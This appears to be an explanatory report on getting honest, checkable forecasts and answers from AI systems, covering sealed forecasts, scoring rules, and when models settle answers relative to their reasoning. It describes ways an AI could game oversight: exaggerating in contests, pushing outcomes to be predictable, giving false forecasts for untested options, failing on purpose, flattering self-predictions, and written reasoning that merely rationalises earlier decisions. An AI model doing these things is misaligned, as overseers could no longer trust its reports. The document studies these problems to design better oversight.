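The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses questions from 2021, keeping only those with known answers, and one is whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for reasons like this. Writing questions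 afterwards from news reports causes a different bias, because newspapers rarely report that nothing happened. In one such dataset, even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

Search tools leak information too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got results about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the Capitol riot in 2021. A model's training cutoff isn't a reliable barrier either. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Biden and Xi that year, then gave the correct date in November when the researchers told it that its cutoff was a month later. The date may have been a guess, since newspaper articles from October had discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues show that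 backtests make it hard to rule out results inflated by leaks, but they don't prove that any published result was inflated this way.

A forecast recorded before the event avoids these leaks because there is no answer yet to leak. It is also harder to reinterpret afterwards if the record contains a precise question. An AI that predicted only "serious trouble" for a company could later count a small fall in profits as a success. Selective reporting is harder to stop. A developer who backtests 50 versions of a model can publish only the best result, and could do the same with 50 sealed forecasts.

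### How to seal a forecast

The one-way function that seals a forecast is usually a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, always produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different result. The steps are:

1. The overseer writes down the question and the rule for deciding the answer, including the deadline and the source that will settle it.
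2. The AI gives its probability.
3. A program adds a long random string, often called a salt.
4. The program hashes the whole text, and the overseer publishes the hash somewhere that nobody can backdate.
5. After the outcome, the overseer reveals the text and the salt. Anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the published one.
6. The overseer scores the forecast.

Cryptographers call a seal hiding if the hash doesn't reveal the forecast, and binding if the forecaster can't swap in another one.

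Without the salt, the seal still binds the AI to its forecast but does not hide the forecast. If the text is just the question followed by "yes" or "no", a reader can hash both versions and see which one matches. Percentages barely help, since the reader has only 101 whole numbers to try, from 0 to 100. With a random 128-bit salt, the reader would have to try up to 3 × 10³⁸ salts for each possible forecast.

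If the program joins the number directly to the salt, a text that begins "70c4" could mean 70% followed by a salt starting "c4", or 7% followed by a salt starting "0c4". The forecaster could then choose between the two after the event. Writing every forecast with the same number of digits prevents this.

An overseer who runs the AI can store its forecasts in an ordinary log that the AI can't edit. Hashes are more useful when reading a forecast early could change the outcome, or when outsiders have to trust the record, for instance because a developer is reporting its own model's results.

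### Sealing many forecasts and revealing one

A hash can show that a forecast existed on a certain date, but not how many others the forecaster sealed that day. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers. A forecaster who seals all 1,024 is certain to have exactly one perfect record and can reveal only that one. The revealed forecasts will match their hashes even if the forecaster knew nothing about the questions.

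The same thing can happen by accident. If 100 models guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 66% chance that at least one gets nine or more right. A developer who then advertises the best model may sincerely believe that it can forecast.

The remedy is to register every forecast before the first event. The register lists the questions, the forecaster and each sealed forecast. The forecaster must later open every forecast, and any left unopened gets the worst possible score. The person with 1,024 sequences would then average exactly five right answers out of ten. Since a forecaster could also register under several names, an overseer should generate the entries automatically from the log of every run of the model.

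Forecasters can also be selective by skipping difficult questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, ranks them by the sum of their scores instead of the average. In its spring 2026 tournament, one bot answered only 51 of the 297 scored questions and finished 41st, although its average would have put it in the top five.

### Rewarding the probability the AI believes

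With the forecasts in hand, the overseer needs a scoring rule that doesn't reward exaggeration. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For an AI that believes an event has a 70% chance:

| Probability reported | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
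|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

If the AI believes p and reports r, its expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². It can't change the first term, so it does best by reporting p, which makes the second term zero. This rule is called strictly proper because any other report does worse on average. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, but counting the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% is not, because it treats 51% and 99% the same.

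Averaging Brier scores over different types of question can hide a forecaster's weakness on one type. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but is moderately good at the rest scores about 0.1, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. An overseer worried about rare disasters should therefore score those questions separately.

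### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Calibration is a familiar test of a forecaster. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days it gave a 70% chance of rain. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecast that gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A forecast that gives five front-runners 10% each, and the others about 0.5% each, is much more useful if one of the five wins, but it is less well calibrated, because one winner among five is 20% and the forecast was 10%.

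*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) explains that a well-informed forecaster can also pass a calibration test while hiding what it knows. If half of all days have an 80% chance of rain and the others have a 20% chance, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated. The Brier score does detect the difference, since the expected penalty is 0.16 for honest forecasts and 0.25 for the vague ones.

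Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts at random in the right way. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes this result. The forecasts must be random because otherwise an adversary who knew the forecaster's method could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time.

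One way to do this is to keep a running tally, for each possible forecast (0%, 10%, 20% and so on), of how many more wet days followed it than it implied. If any tally is zero, the forecaster uses that forecast. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower of which has been too low and the higher too high, and picks between them at random, with probabilities that make their tallies cancel on average. For example, if there have been six more wet days than expected after forecasts of 40%, and three fewer after forecasts of 50%, the forecaster says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Such a pair always exists because a forecast of 0% can't be too high and one of 100% can't be too low. In the long run, the errors fall to roughly the spacing between forecasts, so finer steps make them smaller.

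Later authors showed that forecasters can beat stricter calibration tests in similar ways, as well as many other tests that use only the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed. *A nonmanipulable test* constructs a test that resists such manipulation, which evaluates a forecaster's entire theory, meaning the probabilities it would have given after every possible history. An overseer couldn't collect all of these probabilities, but could give copies of an AI several invented histories and record how its forecasts change.

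Comparing forecasters on the same events is more practical. Feinberg and Stewart proposed a cross-calibration test, in which the tester looks at each combination of forecasts. For example, the tester takes the days when one forecaster says 80% and another says 50%, and checks which forecast is closer to the actual frequency of rain. This test can fail too. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) constructs two forecasters who both pass if an event happens every day forever, because both of their forecasts approach 100%. Yet one forecaster's predictions imply a 50% chance of that endless run, while the other's imply a chance of zero.

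Payment can separate informed forecasters from uninformed ones without such a test. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) looks at whether a forecaster will accept a contract whose payment depends on the outcome. In the rain example, an overseer could pay 0.25 minus the forecaster's Brier penalty each day and charge a daily fee of 0.05. A forecaster who knows which days are likely to be wet would gain 0.04 a day on average, while one who can only say 50% would lose the fee.

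### Contests with one winner

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster wants the best average score. If only the top scorer gets a prize, exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of winning. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it reports 95% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which raises its estimated chance of winning to 80%. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games described a similar strategy of modelling the other entries and searching for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

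A developer who tests many models and keeps only the top scorer runs the same kind of contest, even if no model forecasts strategically. Suppose ten questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A model that forecasts 50% on every question gets an average penalty of 0.25. One that forecasts as if a particular party were certain to win gets either 0 or 1. Its expected penalty is twice as high, but half the time it beats every model that forecast 50%. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky bet can't decide the ranking.

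Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises with its own score and falls as its rivals' average score rises. In the example above, with the rival reporting 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if it honestly reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if it reports 95%. However, the better forecaster wins only slightly more often. When there are many independent events, the organiser can run a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster gets the prize approaches 100%.

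### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that people read can affect what happens. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI publishes a probability p, readers react, and the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

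A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make itself accurate, because f(p) equals p at those values. But none of them gets the best expected Brier score:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one very likely. It has reason to do this even if it doesn't want the bank to fail, because the rule rewards predictable outcomes and the AI can make this outcome more predictable.

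Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, even in some cases where only one forecast would turn out to be accurate if it were made. If a forecast has limited influence on the answer to a yes-or-no question, a designer can choose a rule that makes the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, but no rule can guarantee this for questions with more than two outcomes. They also find that some training methods, such as repeatedly retraining the model as if its forecasts had no effect on the data, lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts.

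Sealing a forecast until after the event keeps its contents from influencing the outcome, but it also keeps anyone from acting on the forecast. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* proposes a compromise, which *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls a counterfactual oracle. The system occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and training uses only those hidden answers. The AI gets no score when anyone reads its answer, so it has no reason to try to influence readers.

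The resulting forecasts describe a world in which nobody has read them. In an experiment from *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), publishing a forecast of a company's profit changed that profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would otherwise have made 100, the AI correctly learns to forecast 100, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 130. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that the overseer always intended to read the answer, and so needs a forecast for the world where someone has read it. But there may be more than one such forecast. The bank example has three, and the choice of which to publish helps decide whether the bank fails. For warnings, the overseer may want the forecast for the world where nobody has read it, because people hope to prevent what the warnings predict.

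Another option, when a forecast could change the outcome, is to make the forecast conditional. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which a forecast of many infections leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them. If the forecast is low, the government does nothing and infections rise, so no single probability can be right. But the AI can correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. This works when the condition accounts for every way the forecast could affect the outcome.

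### Outcomes nobody observes

Conditional forecasts can reward an AI for lying, because the overseer sees the outcome of only one choice. Suppose an AI knows that one repair plan has a 50% chance of working and another has a 10% chance, and the overseer will use whichever plan gets the higher forecast. If the AI is honest, the overseer uses the better plan and the AI's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it says the better plan has only a 5% chance, the overseer uses the worse one and never tests the false forecast, and the AI's expected penalty falls to 0.09.

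Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail in this way even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the overseer's choice. One of their solutions includes the overseer's payoff in the score, so that the AI also does badly if the repair fails. In an older method from Chen and others, the overseer sometimes chooses at random and gives the score more weight when the choice was unlikely. If the overseer tries a plan 10% of the time, the score for that plan counts ten times as much. Choosing at random may be too risky if one of the plans is dangerous.

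Causal questions are harder still. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks whether a Democratic election victory would harm the economy. Even if the economy tends to be worse after Democrats win, the cause might be that voters turn to them when it is already weak. Nobody can replay an election to find out, but researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, are testing AI on such questions with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

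### Checking consistency

An overseer who can't observe an outcome can still check whether an AI's forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, the chance that an event happens by 2040 can't be lower than the chance that it happens by 2035. The chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first.

For instance, an AI might give a 60% chance that a waste store will leak this century and, asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't. These add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong by 7.5 percentage points or more. The overseer can improve on them without waiting until 2100. Taking 7.5 points off each gives 52.5% and 47.5%, which lowers the combined Brier penalty by about 0.011 whether or not the store leaks.

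The AI should commit to each answer without seeing the related questions, for example by having a separate copy answer each one. A copy that sees them all can make its answers consistent without thinking any harder about leaks. Questioning a separate copy in cross-examination relies on the same idea. Paleka and colleagues noted in 2025 that language models weren't very consistent forecasters.

A forecast can pass these consistency checks and still be inaccurate. An AI could give the store a 1% chance of leaking and a 99% chance of not leaking when the true chance of a leak is 40%. A dishonest AI could also base its answers on one false story. The checks are therefore better for finding carelessness than deception, though a false story becomes harder to maintain as the number of separate questions grows.

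### How well AI forecasts in late 2026

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, bots forecast real events in advance. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then compared the combined forecast of the professionals with that of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, with zero meaning equal performance:

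| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Even a real gap as large as the one in spring would be hard to detect. Judging by the spread of scores in that tournament, it would take roughly 1,700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer. Adding more bots didn't help the bot team, which scored −12.08 with all 274 included.

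Other contests have had similar results. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI systems, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. This comparison is weaker because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

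Performance on these questions may not carry over to the ones an overseer most wants to ask. Alexander says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The best human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Alexander cites their estimate in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

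### Predicting their own behaviour

An overseer might also ask an AI to predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, with a separate rate for each exam subject. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, where 1 means the predictions tracked the model's behaviour perfectly and 0 means they did not track it at all.

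| Information available | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 for a different model reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The average behaviour of other models | – | 0.53 |

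The models seem to have a reasonable idea of how AI systems behave but little special knowledge of themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to pushback on any subject. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. When given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The leading models were no better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

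When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing what they used to do. Changing the models' incentives didn't let the researchers fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. An overseer deciding whether to trust a model with a task would probably learn more from its measured behaviour, or from that of similar models, than from its promise to behave well.

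Predicting success at a task may be easier to train, because the overseer can score each prediction against the result. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent states at every step how likely it is to eventually succeed. But an agent has far more control over its own success than over an election. If it has a 70% chance of succeeding, an honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. The agent could avoid any penalty by predicting certain failure and then failing on purpose. Rewarding success as well removes this incentive if the reward is large enough. In this example it must be more than 0.3 points, and 1 point is enough whatever the agent's chance of success.

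## Asking for the answer before or after the reasoning

A forecast has to be made before the outcome is known. When a model has to work out an answer, the overseer must also decide whether the model gives it before or after writing its reasoning. A precommitment requirement allows either order, since the answer only has to come before the check. The agent that crashed the server could meet the requirement by reasoning for several pages and then naming a cause before it learns which log the overseer will open.

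### Three formats

Suppose a company uses a model to decide whether expense claims follow its travel policy. The model could write "reject" and then explain why. It could go through the receipts and the policy before deciding. Or it could record a provisional "reject", go through the receipts, and give a final decision that may differ.

Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on what came before it. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, use this to compare the first two formats. For a question q, an answer a and reasoning r, the probability of a response is:

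- answer first: P(a | q) × P(r | q, a)
- reasoning first: P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

When the model gives its answer first, the answer a doesn't depend on the written reasoning r, so the reasoning can't have helped produce it. If the model instead gives a provisional answer a₀, then its reasoning, then a final answer a₁, the probability of the whole response to a question q is P(a₀ | q) × P(r | q, a₀) × P(a₁ | q, a₀, r), so the provisional answer can influence both the reasoning and the final answer.

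Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Each format has a different weakness here:

| Format | What the overseer gets | Cost in accuracy | Risk to faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | An answer that the explanation can't have influenced | Often large on problems with several steps | The explanation comes too late to have produced the answer |
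| Reasoning, then answer | Working that a monitor can read before the model answers | Usually the smallest | The reasoning may justify an answer the model had already settled on |
| Provisional answer, reasoning, final answer | A record of whether the answer changed | The model may stick to a poor first answer | An unchanged answer doesn't show whether the reasoning mattered |

### What answering first costs

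In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared answering before reasoning with answering after it on three sets of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that writes from left to right, lost up to 67% of its accuracy when it answered first, and got only about 23% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K right.

Answering before reasoning lowers accuracy less when a model can answer from memory or by a quick judgement. Cox and colleagues asked small models four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a historical statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether some behaviour is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The models answered either without reasoning or after writing some.

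| Task | Gemma 2 9B, no reasoning | Gemma 2 9B, reasoning first | Qwen 2.5 7B, no reasoning | Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 87.0% |
| Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 78.4% | 88.6% |
| Social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 87.0% |

An overseer could therefore ask for an immediate answer about social behaviour with almost no loss of accuracy, but not about logic, where guessing alone would get half of the questions right.

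A model that puts its answer first on the page may not have settled it first. Diffusion language models can fill in tokens in any order, often starting with the ones they are most confident about. When Yu and colleagues asked one such model, LLaDA, for the answer first, it lost at most 14% of its accuracy. It wrote each response in 256 steps, with the answer at the top of the page. It settled the answer at about step 10 when the problem was to add three numbers, and at about step 203 when the formula had nested operations.

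*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) finds that a diffusion model can fix its final answer before it finishes the reasoning that appears above it. Delaying the answer improved accuracy in all three models tested. An overseer would need a log of when the model fixed each token to know whether the answer or the reasoning came first.

Reasoning first can also do harm. Lin and colleagues studied models that control cars and robot arms using camera images. When they replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect version before it chose an action, its navigation score fell from 72% to 12%, so a mistake in the reasoning can lead directly to a wrong action. Among stronger models, those trained to decide first and explain afterwards did better than those trained to reason first. But the two groups also differed in other parts of their training, so the order may not explain the whole gain.

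Reasoning also doesn't help if it leaves out the fact that matters. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, even though the car has to be at the car wash. The error rate was 85–100% for every version of the prompt, with or without extended reasoning.

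In Jo's first run, reasoning seemed to help, but 31 responses hit the 1,024-token limit before reaching an answer, so they didn't count as wrong. The improvement disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) had found that a template for structured reasoning helped with the same question, but the benefit disappeared when the model had to give its conclusion first. Such a template didn't fix Qwen3-8B's answers: when Jo combined one with an assigned role, the model recommended walking every time.

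### Early tests of written reasoning

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing cues that favoured a particular answer. The models often followed the cue and then explained their answer without mentioning the cue. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that this reduced accuracy by up to 36%.

In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or added mistakes to it, then asked for an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short often didn't change the answer, especially in larger models, according to the summary in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026).

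Also in 2023, Zhang, Press and colleagues described how errors can snowball when a model makes further false claims to support a wrong answer it gave earlier. For example, a model might say that 91 is prime, then justify this by claiming that 7 doesn't divide 91. The same model might get the division right if asked about it separately. Asking for the answer first makes this kind of error more likely because the model writes its whole explanation after committing to an answer.

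Errors can also snowball when the model reasons first. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) finds that when a model's first reasoning step is wrong, its final answer usually is too. This is weaker evidence of snowballing than it looks, since a hard question could cause both errors independently.

Jo cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which even models trained specifically to reason mentioned the hints they had used only 25–39% of the time.

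### Finding the answer before the reasoning begins

To find early internal decisions, Cox and colleagues recorded the activations of five small models at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations for questions that a model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". The more closely the activations for a new question align with the resulting direction, the more likely the model is to answer "yes".

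They measured how well this works by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic, where reasoning tended to help most.

To test whether the direction affects the answer as well as predicting it, the researchers steered the model by adding multiples of the direction to its activations as it wrote. This flipped answers more often than steering equally strongly in a random direction. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and used this to justify a wrong answer. In other cases, a model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

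The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced the answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. The steering also had little effect on the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested.

Even when researchers can predict a model's answer before it reasons, the model may still change it. The probes predicted answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, yet every model changed more than half of its correct answers on that task when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a misleading version. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis had much less effect. It changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models generally didn't need their own reasoning to reach these answers.

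Esakkiraja and colleagues studied how two reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, using two sets of tasks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the reasoning began, a probe could predict the decision with an AUC above 0.9. Its early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

The paper's summary says that steering flipped 7–79% of decisions, depending on the model and tasks. With the strongest steering and reasoning switched on, the detailed results range from 11% to 79%:

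| Model | Tasks | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction flipped none of the decisions, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

When steering changed the model's decision, the reasoning often justified the new one. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, its reasoning justified setting the volume to 100. Two other models classified the changes in reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, and in 53 of these they found that the reasoning had invented supporting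 facts.

Writing out its reasoning didn't protect Qwen3-4B from steering either. On When2Call, steering prevented 49% of its tool calls when it reasoned and only 18% when it didn't. This may be because the steering stayed on throughout the reasoning, so it influenced more text when the response was longer.

### When the answer stops changing

Researchers can also find out, without training a probe, when a model settles on an answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, make the model answer immediately, and compare each early answer with the one it gives after the full reasoning.

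In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models on maths, logic and science questions. They looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, this sentence typically raised confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most influential one. The models often hedged or rechecked their work in later sentences, but the answer barely changed.

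The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. These figures cover only questions where reasoning clearly helped, because the researchers excluded any that the model could answer correctly without it.

They also altered 20% of the numbers either before or after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. The answer stayed the same 95% of the time when the altered numbers came after the boundary, but only 61% of the time when they came before it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when they altered numbers before the boundary they also deleted everything after it, including any rechecking in which the model might have caught the errors.

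A developer can save money by ending the reasoning once the answer has stopped changing. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect this point and cut up to 55% of the reasoning with some models and tasks. The effect on performance varied, although they describe it as negligible. For gpt-oss-20b on a standard set of maths problems, cutting 26% of the reasoning kept 98% of the original accuracy, while cutting 39% kept only 89%. On logic puzzles, cutting just 6% lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

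On other tasks, models commit to an answer more gradually. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut models' reasoning at nine points and sampled 16 continuations from each to see how often they led to the same solution. Commitment to the final solution built up over much of the reasoning. It jumped by 11 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b and 44 in Qwen3-1.7B when the model first tested a value.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, started even earlier, making models answer before any reasoning and then after each sentence. The share of questions on which the answer never changed depended heavily on the task:

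| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 53–88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Maths problems, mostly with numeric answers | 8–31% |

### Why the results differ

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that two Qwen 2.5 models rarely answered correctly early in their reasoning. The models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, each worked through 200 GSM8K problems, and Garcia made them answer after each step. Of the problems they eventually got right, they answered only 3.5% and 4.1% correctly after the first step, or about four problems each. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 1.5% with no reasoning to 14% after two steps, 27% after three, and 56% with its full reasoning.

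#### Difficulty and the number of possible answers

Garcia's result is compatible with the probing studies, because few models can do a multi-step calculation before they start writing. Cox and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment, where early activations predicted the answer least well on the logic task.

*Reasoning Theater* shows the effect of difficulty in much larger models. It evaluates DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, while another model reading the text couldn't predict the answer until later. According to the probe, DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident in its final answer throughout 215 of 522 MMLU responses. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually.

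The number of possible answers also affects how often early and final answers match. Suppose a model has settled 20% of its answers before reasoning, and guesses at random when someone makes it answer the rest early. Its early and final answers will match 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, 40% with four options, and only about 20% when the answer could be any number, even though the model settled the same share of answers before reasoning in each case. Studies should therefore report how much agreement guessing alone would produce.

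#### The method of looking

A probe can fail because it is the wrong kind. In *Reasoning Theater*, simple probes that read one token's activations did little better than chance, while probes that combined information from many tokens worked well. Cox and colleagues succeeded with simple probes, but those probes always read the same position and had to distinguish only two answers.

Jo used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. As a test, Jo gave it activations from the point where Qwen3-8B was already writing its recommendation to walk. It was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer Qwen3-8B was going to give, and in 11 of 16 when asked whether Qwen3-8B would say "walk" or "drive". A researcher who had asked only the open question might have concluded that the activations contained no decision.

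Forcing an answer has a different weakness. It may push a model to settle on something it would otherwise have kept considering, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge. The exact wording of the prompt may matter less. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) finds that when a model also answers without the added prompt, the two answers are either both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases.

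#### Answers stated inside the reasoning

Tests that corrupt a model's reasoning can mistake copying for thinking. Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia gave models solutions in which either the steps or this last line could be wrong, then measured how often they gave the correct answer:

| Steps | Last line | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
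| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The last line, which stated the answer, mattered far more than the reasoning steps. When Garcia corrupted the final third of ordinary solutions, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. With the answer line removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. An experimenter who left that line in could have concluded that the model's important reasoning happened at the end.

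This weakness largely disappears in bigger models. Qwen 2.5 7B followed a wrong last line every time, but the 32B version did so only 1% of the time. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise finds that models, especially larger ones, can reach the right answer after corrupted reasoning. They sometimes do so even when the researchers remove the question, so they can't simply be solving it again. An overseer therefore can't treat a correct answer as evidence that the reasoning above it is sound.

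### Choosing a format

For most questions, the overseer should let the model reason, have it commit to an answer, and then reveal the check. This keeps the benefit of written reasoning, but the overseer has to make sure the model can't find the check while it reasons, for example by searching the overseer's files.

How much the reasoning reveals depends on the question. On an easy expense claim, the model may have settled on "reject" before its first sentence and then written a justification. On a claim with 40 receipts in three currencies, it probably needs to write out the sums, so a monitor is more likely to see a real mistake or a bad motive. An overseer can estimate whether the model needs the reasoning by testing it on similar claims with and without reasoning.

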